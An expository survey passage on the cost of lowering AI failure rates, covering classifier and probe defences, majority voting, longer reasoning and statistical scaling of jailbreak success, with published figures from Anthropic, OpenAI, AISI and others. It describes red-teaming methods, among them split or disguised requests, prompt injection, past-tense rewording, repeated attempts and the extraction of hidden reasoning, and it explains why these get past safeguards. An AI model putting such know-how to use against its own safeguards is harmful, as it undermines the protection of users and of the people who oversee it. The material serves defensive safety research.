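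Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of spending more on the same kind of classifier. With the rate of false alarms held fixed, larger classifiers and those trained on more data caught more attacks. Varying the training examples in more ways generally helped too. The researchers didn't fit a formula to these trends, so the experiments don't show how much more data or computing it would take to cut the failure rate by a factor of ten. Adding examples of harmless topics improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifier learned the boundary between harmful and harmless content more precisely.

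### A cascade and a probe

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes Anthropic made in response.

The researchers first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took 50% more computing, because a larger model now checked the answers.

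They then built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which blocks them or lets them through. A false alarm by the small classifier uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can make the small classifier very sensitive. It costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade should cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient large classifier accounted for a factor of 3, and the cascade accounted for a factor of about 1.8.

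The last step was to replace the small classifier with a probe, which reads the activations of the model it protects. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score for each token. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open Google model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores decides whether to block the exchange.

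| System | Computing (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand test queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 1/29 as much computing as the first. Anthropic estimates that this is roughly 1% of the computing used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The company also says refusals fell by 87%, comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38 points. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, refusals fell by about a third. They rose slightly when the probe replaced the small classifier.

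A test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers gives cleaner evidence that a change of method can reduce the computing needed to reach a given failure rate. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the large classifier. A cascade of the two let through fewer than the large classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computing. The attacks and the grader were also the same for each system, so only the method differed. The cascade did better partly because a probe and a classifier share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do. But these attackers had never faced the probe, and might have found ways around it if they had.

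### Did serious vulnerabilities become rarer?

The rate at which testers discovered serious vulnerabilities fell by a factor of 3.7 between the first system and the last. This is different from an attack success rate. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Once somebody has found one, others can reuse it.

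The rates rest on very few discoveries. If discoveries occur at random at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, from which one can calculate a 95% interval for the true rate:

| System | Discoveries | Queries | 95% interval per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
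| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

Any rate between 0.0100 and 0.0205 lies inside all four intervals. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, testers would find at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the last system about 15% of the time. The last system's true rate could be nearly twice the first system's or less than a hundredth of it.

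Together, the three later systems had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading requests and answers together helped, but the data aren't enough to rank the three later systems.

The tests also used different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first system, Claude Opus 4 for the next two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them. For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The lower payments may have discouraged testers from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions, which count as serious vulnerabilities.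 Testers also no longer used up credits when they sent queries. If this led them to send more queries per hour of work, the rate per query would fall without the system being any safer.

Outside the bounty programme, expert testers using automated tools did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, against the cascade of two classifiers. So there is strong evidence that Anthropic made its protection much cheaper, but much weaker evidence that it made serious vulnerabilities rarer.

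### More labels or a better probe

To train a probe, a developer needs labelled examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much additional labels help, using 20 models and between 32 and a million labels. Their measure, probe error, is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of one wanted and one unwanted example the wrong way round. Guessing gives 0.5. For probes that distinguish true from false statements in the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted

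E = F + (0.5 − F)·3,400/(3,400 + D·√N), with F = 0.15·N^(−0.22)

where E is the probe error, D the number of labels, N the size of the monitored model in billions of parameters, and F the floor. The formula gives these errors:

| Labels | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.324 | 0.185 |
| 10,000 | 0.144 | 0.076 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 | 0.060 |
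| 1,000,000 | 0.098 | 0.059 |

For the smaller model, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels lowers the probe's error by 28%, but going on to a million lowers it by less than another 5%. No number of labels makes the smaller model's probe as good as the larger model's probe with 10,000. A developer who releases a larger model can therefore get a better probe without collecting more labels.

The floor falls slowly as models grow. Each doubling of model size multiplies it by 0.86, so cutting it tenfold would take a model about 35,000 times as large. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, each doubling multiplies the floor by 0.76, so the model would need to be about 340 times as large. Both figures are long extrapolations. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the error at a million labels fell only about threefold, from 0.18 to 0.056. Wu and Wei treated the error at a million labels as the floor, so the data don't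 rule out further gains from many more labels.

Which method has the lower error can depend on how many labels the developer uses. For the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, a simple probe that reads only the last token had a lower error than a probe that reads every token in every layer, but only below about 9,100 labels. A developer who compared them with 1,000 labels each would choose the last-token probe, which does worse with a million.

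In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared spending more with changing the method when building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured error as a weighted average of missed attacks and false alarms. One standard design had an error of 3.53%, mainly because it missed attacks hidden in very long inputs. Training it on long inputs lowered the error to 2.38% but cost 22 times as much. A different design, found by an automated search, reached 2.53% after training only on short inputs. The search also cost something, but the developer can reuse the design for later probes.

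The researchers also trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best probe. This lowered the error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. Replacing the simplest design with the best lowered it by 3.9 points.

As at Anthropic, a cascade worked well. One that combined a probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. The probe the researchers selected for further tests still missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

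### A probe for cyber misuse

In November 2026, Reflection AI published results for a more elaborate probe, which carries information forward from one token to the next. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded attacks on the company's Beam model. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded. The probe flagged most of these, reducing the share that succeeded unflagged to 0.56%, or about 15-fold. At that setting, it also flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions, many of them about security, and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

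The paper's headline figure is a 0.6% loss in the speed at which the system produces text. But the researchers ran the probe on a fifth graphics processor, added to the four that ran the model, so output per processor fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared the original four, the loss in speed was 4.8% at the same load. A company short of processors would therefore get more output from them by sharing.

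Detection kept improving as the training data grew to about a million labelled passages, with no clear plateau. But Cunningham and colleagues found no benefit from training their simpler probe on more than about a quarter of their data. The probes' different designs may explain this. In Reflection AI's tests, a probe without memory of earlier tokens did about as well as the new probe when trained on 10,000 passages, but gained less from additional data when it had to locate the harmful part of a conversation.

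The 15-fold cut also overstates the protection against a persistent attacker. The recorded attacks covered 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. At least one attack succeeded for 77 of them without the probe and for 16 with it, only about a fivefold reduction. The attacking program also received no feedback from the probe, so it couldn't learn to avoid it. Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

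## Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A developer can also lower a failure rate without changing the model, by using more computation on each answer. The simplest way is to have the model answer the same question several times and return the most common answer. If each attempt is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority answer is wrong 0.86% of the time with 5 attempts and 0.09% with 9. The failure rate therefore falls almost exponentially with the number of attempts, and each factor of ten takes about four more.

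The number of extra attempts needed to cut a majority vote's failure rate by a factor of ten depends on how often a single attempt errs. If a single attempt has an error rate of p and there are already many attempts, every two more multiply the vote's failure rate by about 4p(1 − p). A tenfold cut then takes about 4.5 more attempts if p is 10%, 26 if it is 30% and 113 if it is 40%.

Now suppose that the model always gets 1% of questions wrong, and errs independently 10% of the time on the rest:

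| Attempts | Independent errors only | Always wrong on 1% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 0.089% | 1.09% |
| 13 | 0.0099% | 1.01% |
| 17 | 0.0011% | 1.00% |

Voting removes the random errors and leaves the systematic ones, so the failure rate stops at 1%.

Errors can also be partly correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the lowest failure rate that voting can reach when each voter errs if a hidden score falls below a cut-off, and any two voters' scores have correlation ρ. With unlimited voters, the failure rate falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ), where ε is a single voter's error rate and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If ε is 10%, this floor is 0.0025% for ρ = 0.1, 0.5% for ρ = 0.25 and 3.5% for ρ = 0.5. Voting can therefore cut the failure rate by more than three factors of ten when ρ = 0.1, but only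 by a factor of about three when ρ = 0.5.

### Floors in real votes

Real models reach the floor quickly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed records of two Llama 3 models attempting each of a set of school maths problems up to 10,000 times. Voting lowered the smaller model's failure rate from 23% to 13% and the larger one's from 7% to 3%. On harder problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's failure rate fell from about 73% to 55% within about 64 attempts and barely improved after that. The largest of these three reductions was only a little more than twofold.

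Voting cannot lower the failure rate below the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. On those questions, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting over 64 attempts raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered it on 56.6% of the questions. Agreement between attempts did not reliably indicate a correct answer, since even where the attempts agreed most, the winning answer was right only about half the time.

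These are small, old models, and a stronger model should have a lower floor. But it will still have one if there are any questions on which it gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

When a model attempts a problem many times, at least one attempt is often right. The smaller Llama model found the right answer at least once for practically every school maths problem. If a program can check answers, as a test suite does for code, one right attempt is enough. For a single problem that the model solves with probability s per attempt, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − s)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. Bay and Yearick show that across many problems of varying difficulty, the share left unsolved can follow a power law instead. If the values of s are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is 1/(n + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% unsolved, 99 leave 1% and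 999 leave 0.1%. Hard problems have the same effect here as rare failure modes do in software testing.

Voting across different models helps only if they fail on different questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models failed on 15.7% of the questions, while the best single model failed on 9.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have failed on only 1.6%.

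Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for the questions that no choice between answers can rescue. All 67 models in the study, including several of the leading models of mid-2026, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. The 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. (Some of the 17 could be errors in the answer key or the automatic grader, which would produce the same floor.)

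Chen also proves that one can't work out this floor from how often pairs of models fail together. Suppose three models each err on half of all questions, and any two of them err independently. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, and the statistics for each pair would be the same in both cases. A developer therefore has to measure the floor directly, on questions with known answers.

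### A million steps without an error

Under the right conditions, voting can cut a failure rate by many factors of ten. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage, correctly made all 1,048,575 moves in the shortest solution for 20 disks.

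The researchers didn't fix the number of votes. For each move, they kept asking the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, with k = 3. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote fails with probability

1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

and takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average. Each extra vote of lead divides the failure rate by about p/(1 − p), so the curve is again exponential. It is also cheaper than a fixed majority, because the extra votes go only to moves on which the answers disagree. At p = 90%, a lead of 3 gives a failure rate of 0.14% for an average of 3.7 votes. A fixed majority needs 9 attempts to get below that.

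The cost of the whole task is roughly

c·s·k/(v·(2p − 1))

where c is the price of one reply, s the number of steps and v the share of replies that the system accepts as valid. The lead k only has to grow with the logarithm of s. Suppose the model errs once in 1,000 replies, which is about the rate Meyerson and colleagues report for short replies. A lead of 2 then fails about once in a million steps, which gives roughly a one in three chance of finishing this puzzle without an error. A lead of 3 fails about once in a billion, and the chance rises to 99.9%. One more vote per step therefore buys three factors of ten.

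Several conditions made this possible:

- The prompt contained the strategy for the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out.
- Each reply covered one move. Longer replies seldom match each other in every move, which multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m − 1) for replies of m moves. With an error rate of 1% per move, replies of 500 moves would make the task about 150 times as expensive.
- Each move had one right answer, and the model gave it more often than any other.
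- A program threw away replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had started going round in circles.
- The errors were nearly independent.

The last condition is the hardest to check in advance. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. That is encouraging, but the full puzzle could still contain up to about 300 moves on which both runs would fail. In the full run, one move took 18 votes before the right answer won, which would be practically impossible if the model's error rate were only one in 1,000 replies on every move. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on that move, voting would have selected the wrong answer and the whole solution would have failed.

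Jailbreaks are designed to make the model fail, and every attempt receives the same attack, so the failures are not independent. Longer reasoning might work better against jailbreaks, since it gives the model a chance to detect that an instruction comes from an attacker.

### OpenAI's experiments with longer reasoning

In January 2025, OpenAI published *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. It tested whether two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks better when they reason for longer. The researchers only varied the amount of reasoning and didn't train the models against the attacks.

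Most of the tasks had clear rules. In the maths tasks, the attacker controlled the text between two markers, which the prompt told the model to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7. Another task used a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The attackers' methods included prompts full of examples of the wrong behaviour, an automated attacker that learned from up to 25 attempts, and inputs optimised with access to the model's parameters.

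In many of these tasks, attack success fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning, as long as the attacker's resources stayed the same. With the web pages, it reached zero in most settings. In some maths tasks it rose at first, probably because the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, which requires being able to solve the problem.

When requests sought help with wrongdoing, more reasoning almost always made the models more robust to a fixed collection of known jailbreaks. But the automated attacker, which could reword the requests, succeeded within a few attempts however long the models reasoned. It usually did this by removing the harmful intent, which often left a question the rules allowed the model to answer. A related test put the requests in the past tense. When asked how people used to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, the model described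 some general methods. The grader counted this as a failure, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in the answer.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this plateau to the mismatch between the grader and the models' rules. That explanation is plausible, and it means the failure rate stops falling because of how failure is defined. A developer who wants the model to refuse such questions has to change the rules, because longer reasoning only makes the model apply the existing rules more carefully.

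More reasoning didn't always help within a task either. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on answers with a typical amount. The researchers think the model got stuck in unproductive loops, much like GPT-4.1-mini in its longest replies.

The study's charts don't reveal which kind of cost curve the models follow. They show reasoning on a logarithmic axis without numbers, and many show attack success only as a colour. An exponential, a power law and a curve with a floor of 0.1% could all look like a fall to zero. The study gives exact figures for a test with 40 human attackers, who didn't know how much reasoning the model was using:

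| Reasoning level of o1-preview | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks developed at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Both measures improved about twofold between the lowest and highest levels, far short of a factor of ten. The success rate of attacks developed at other levels barely fell after level 3. The study doesn't report how much reasoning each level used, so it is unknown how much extra computation this improvement required.

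### Tests on newer models

*Safety Paradox* (2026) reports reasoning length and attack success for a jailbreak against GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The jailbreak worked 98.7% of the time without reasoning, 91.2% with 55 tokens of reasoning, 6.9% with 484 and 0.2% with 3,843. Each tenfold cut in the success rate took about 380 more tokens between 55 and 484 tokens, and about 2,200 more between 484 and 3,843. The number of extra tokens needed rose more slowly than it would under a power law, because each tenfold cut multiplied the total by about 7 in the first range but only about 4 in the second.

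This one method cut the failure rate by more than two and a half factors of ten, although three data points are too few to establish the shape of a curve. It also took 70 times as much reasoning per answer, and that extra reasoning is needed for every query.

Other models gained less from longer reasoning. The same jailbreak's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 99.0% to 33.7% with about 600 tokens of reasoning. For several other leading models, longer reasoning gave inconsistent protection or made the attack more successful. *Safety Paradox* attributes the gains to OpenAI's practice of training models to recall the safety rules while they reason. If that is right, the extra tokens help only because the developer has already paid for that training.

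Against a stronger attacker, even a recent OpenAI model gained very little from longer reasoning. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra with prompt injections written by a model trained to attack it. Single attempts succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. Going from low to high effort therefore cut the attacker's success rate by less than a tenth.

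### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated OpenAI's experiment on 12 open models and then changed what counted as a failure. They set reasoning lengths between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer at once, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

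When only the final answer counted, the results resembled OpenAI's. With 160 times as much reasoning, the share of injected instructions that the model QwQ-32B followed fell from about 65% to 25%. If the decline followed a power law, cutting that share by a factor of ten would take roughly 200,000 times as much reasoning. On plainly harmful requests, longer reasoning made little difference to any of the models.

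The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted unsafe text in the reasoning itself. For one model with 14 billion parameters, the failure rate under prompt injection rose from about 10% to more than 80%. Every additional token gives the model another chance to write something unsafe. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

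How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that a prompt injection usually has to change the final output to succeed, so unsafe reasoning that the model then rejects may do no harm. But an attacker who wants a password or instructions for a weapon can use them just as well from the reasoning as from the answer.

Many companies hide the reasoning, which removes most but not all of this problem. Some models can use tools while they reason, so a bad step can take effect before the model gives a final answer. In a simulation of this, one model's rate of unsafe tool calls rose from 0% to about 13% as its reasoning limit increased from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public contest, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

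### Robust models gain more

Another exception in OpenAI's study was images with small changes designed to mislead a model. Even with the most reasoning, 39% of these attacks succeeded, down from 46%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this is because a model can't use reasoning to resist an attack that has already corrupted what it sees. Extra computing should therefore help more if the model has had adversarial training.

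They compared three related models on 200 attacked images, with and without written reasoning before the answer:

| Adversarial training | Failure rate without reasoning | Failure rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 55.5% |
| Light | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Extensive | 38.0% | 27.0% |

The gains are in the predicted order, but this is weak evidence. The model without adversarial training improved on 13 images and the lightly trained one on 19, a difference that could easily be chance. Two much larger models that also lacked adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 percentage points, which at least suggests that larger size doesn't substitute for it.

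A test with stronger attacks gives clearer results. The attacker used the model's parameters to alter an image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer. The defence was a sentence in the prompt that described the image correctly, with an instruction to trust it over the picture. Adding the sentence once raised the average number of steps needed against the extensively trained model from 25 to 51, and repeating it five times raised the number to 63. For the untrained model, adding the sentence raised the number from 6 to 7, and repeating it had no further effect. Most of the gain came from the first use of the sentence, so the experiment is better evidence of whether a model can use a defensive instruction than of the value of extra computing.

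McDonald and colleagues also gave light adversarial training to the image-processing part of a reasoning model that had gained little from thinking for longer. After that, thousands of tokens of reasoning made the model significantly more robust. A developer therefore can't work out how much reasoning it takes to cut the failure rate by a factor of ten without considering how much adversarial training the model has already had.

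## Jailbreak rates depend on how hard the attacker tries

A developer can lower a model's attack success rate by allowing attackers fewer attempts, without improving the model. If an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on each attempt and the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time. If the developer cuts that chance to 1 in 100,000, the attacker needs 100,000 attempts for the same 63% chance of success.

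| Chance per attempt | Success within 100 attempts | Success within 10,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | 6,931 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 69,314 |

The attack budget also affects the shape of the cost curve. Suppose each $1 million a developer spends cuts the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds by a factor of ten, starting from 1%. In a test with one attempt per request, the measured success rate falls exponentially with spending. In a test with 10,000 attempts per request, it stays near 100% after the first million, then falls to 63% after the second and 9.5% after the third. A developer who relied on the second test might give up after the first million, even though that money had cut the chance per attempt tenfold.

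Published rates often come from attacks with different budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, which makes the results hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks. When they sent the same requests repeatedly without any changes, the measured success rate was 100% with a grader that only checked for refusal phrases and 50% with a stricter one. The researchers' informal reading suggested 42%. So a model that refuses a request once may well answer it when it is sent again.

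Attackers can also try harder by sending follow-up messages. In 2026 Cisco, the network equipment company, compared attacks that send one message with attacks that continue the conversation. The success rate was higher in the longer attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, rising from 2.19% to 11.16% (about fivefold), and for GPT-5.4, rising from 2.74% to 24.68% (about ninefold). It fell for some of the 15 models, including three from Amazon, so there is no fixed multiplier for converting single-message rates into multi-message rates.

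### Why the average follows a power law

Repeated attempts to jailbreak a model follow the same pattern as repeated attempts at maths problems of varying difficulty. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama models using a set of 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew, but the average of that chance over all the requests followed a power law for most of the models.

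Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the share of requests not yet jailbroken after N attempts falls as N^(−b) if, for small p, the density of requests with per-attempt success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, no other distribution produces this power law. A smaller b means more requests are very hard to jailbreak. On this curve, the attacker needs more additional attempts for each further tenfold reduction in the share not yet jailbroken.

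The jailbreak rate for one small Llama model didn't follow a power law. Attackers got the model to answer every request within their budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rate's rise.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to estimate the result from a smaller test. They assume that the chances of the different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The method has three steps:

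1. Attack each request n times and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most likely.
3. Calculate the expected success rate S(N) for a larger number of attempts, N.

For large N, the formula is

S(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. A second version starts from the measured success rate at n attempts and did better in most cases:

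S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n))·(n/N)^α

Suppose that 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and α is 0.4. The formula then predicts 84% for 1,000 attempts and 94% for 10,000. (The paper describes a small α as a sign that risk rises quickly with more attempts, but the formula implies the opposite.)

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two graders. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method assumes that each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, so it predicts that a request that resisted all 100 attempts will resist every later one. That method was off by 12.04 points.

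The Beta estimator's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and underestimates are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

Some requests may be unbreakable, however many times the attacker tries. If they make up a share π of all requests, the attacker's success rate levels off at 1 − π, and Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case. But after 100 failed attempts, we can't tell whether a request has no chance of success or a 1 in a million chance per attempt.

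Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In attacks with up to 10,000 random variations of each request, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, instead of staying constant. Biroli gets a better fit by assuming that the logarithms of the chances follow a bell curve. For two small Qwen models, this assumption predicted the share of requests still resisting to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and almost 2 for the Beta estimator. A rising exponent would also explain why the Beta estimates were usually too low.

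Biroli's method, however, needed three times as many answers as the attack it predicted. The fit used 300 answers to each of 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request. The results also depend heavily on the grader. People who read a sample of one model's answers judged only 14% of those flagged by the main grader to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter grader. Under stricter grading, up to 43 of the 400 requests produced no answer judged harmful in 10,000 attempts.

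### How two defences swap places

A defence that looks worse after one attempt can be much better after 100. Suppose that under defence A, every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Under defence B, 5% of requests have a 50% chance on each attempt, and the rest have a chance of only 1 in 100,000. If attempts are independent, 1% of requests succeed under A after one attempt, compared with about 2.5% under B. After 100 attempts, about 63% have succeeded at least once under A, compared with about 5% under B.

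| Attempts per request | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 14% |

If the developer of defence B makes the weak requests as hard as the others, the success rate for single attempts falls from 2.5% to 0.001%, or by more than three factors of ten. At 10,000 attempts, it falls only from 14% to 9.5%. The measured improvement therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes.

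Biroli's model has the same property. For a given average difficulty, a wider spread of difficulty makes an AI model weaker against a few attempts but safer against many.

Real defences can lose a large lead in this way. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to an open Google model. One defence stopped 99.8% of the attempts and another stopped 95.6%, so the first failed about 22 times less often. But its 20 or so failures were spread over 12 requests, while the second defence's roughly 440 were all on the same 10. The attacker therefore eventually succeeded on about as many requests against either defence, and the difference between 12 and 10 could be chance.

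The first defence has the model judge the request as part of its answer, so every new attempt gets a new judgement. The second uses a separate classifier. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the check separate from the answer, although they didn't measure how much computing this takes or how many needless refusals it causes.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack against GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the 15th.

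### How long experts need

Another way to measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks is to time how long a successful attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, an increase of about 40-fold, or 1.6 factors of ten. Even so, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

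The expert broke the first system with a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The second system required a new attack, but if that attack became public, the next person might also need only minutes. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that plays the attacker), calls time a "pretty rough metric" in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

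Protection also varied widely between topics and companies. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful topics, a 30-fold gap that is nearly as large as the improvement over six months. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours. Models with public parameters are especially hard to protect because attackers can remove the safety training and switch off any classifiers.

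More capable models weren't much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. But it doesn't report how much the companies spent, so the 40-fold rise doesn't give us a cost for each factor of ten.

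In 2026 AISI tested a newer OpenAI model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team broke them in about six hours. According to The Decoder, the model was GPT-5.5, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies reported for topics outside biology. The two results come from different models and topics, so they don't establish a trend, though companies may have extended their strongest protection to hacking.

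Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of attacker effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program searches for jailbreaks, the attacker pays mainly for computing and queries, so a count of expert hours leaves out most of the cost.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit FAR.AI estimate the cost in dollars. They tested each of four models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

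| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

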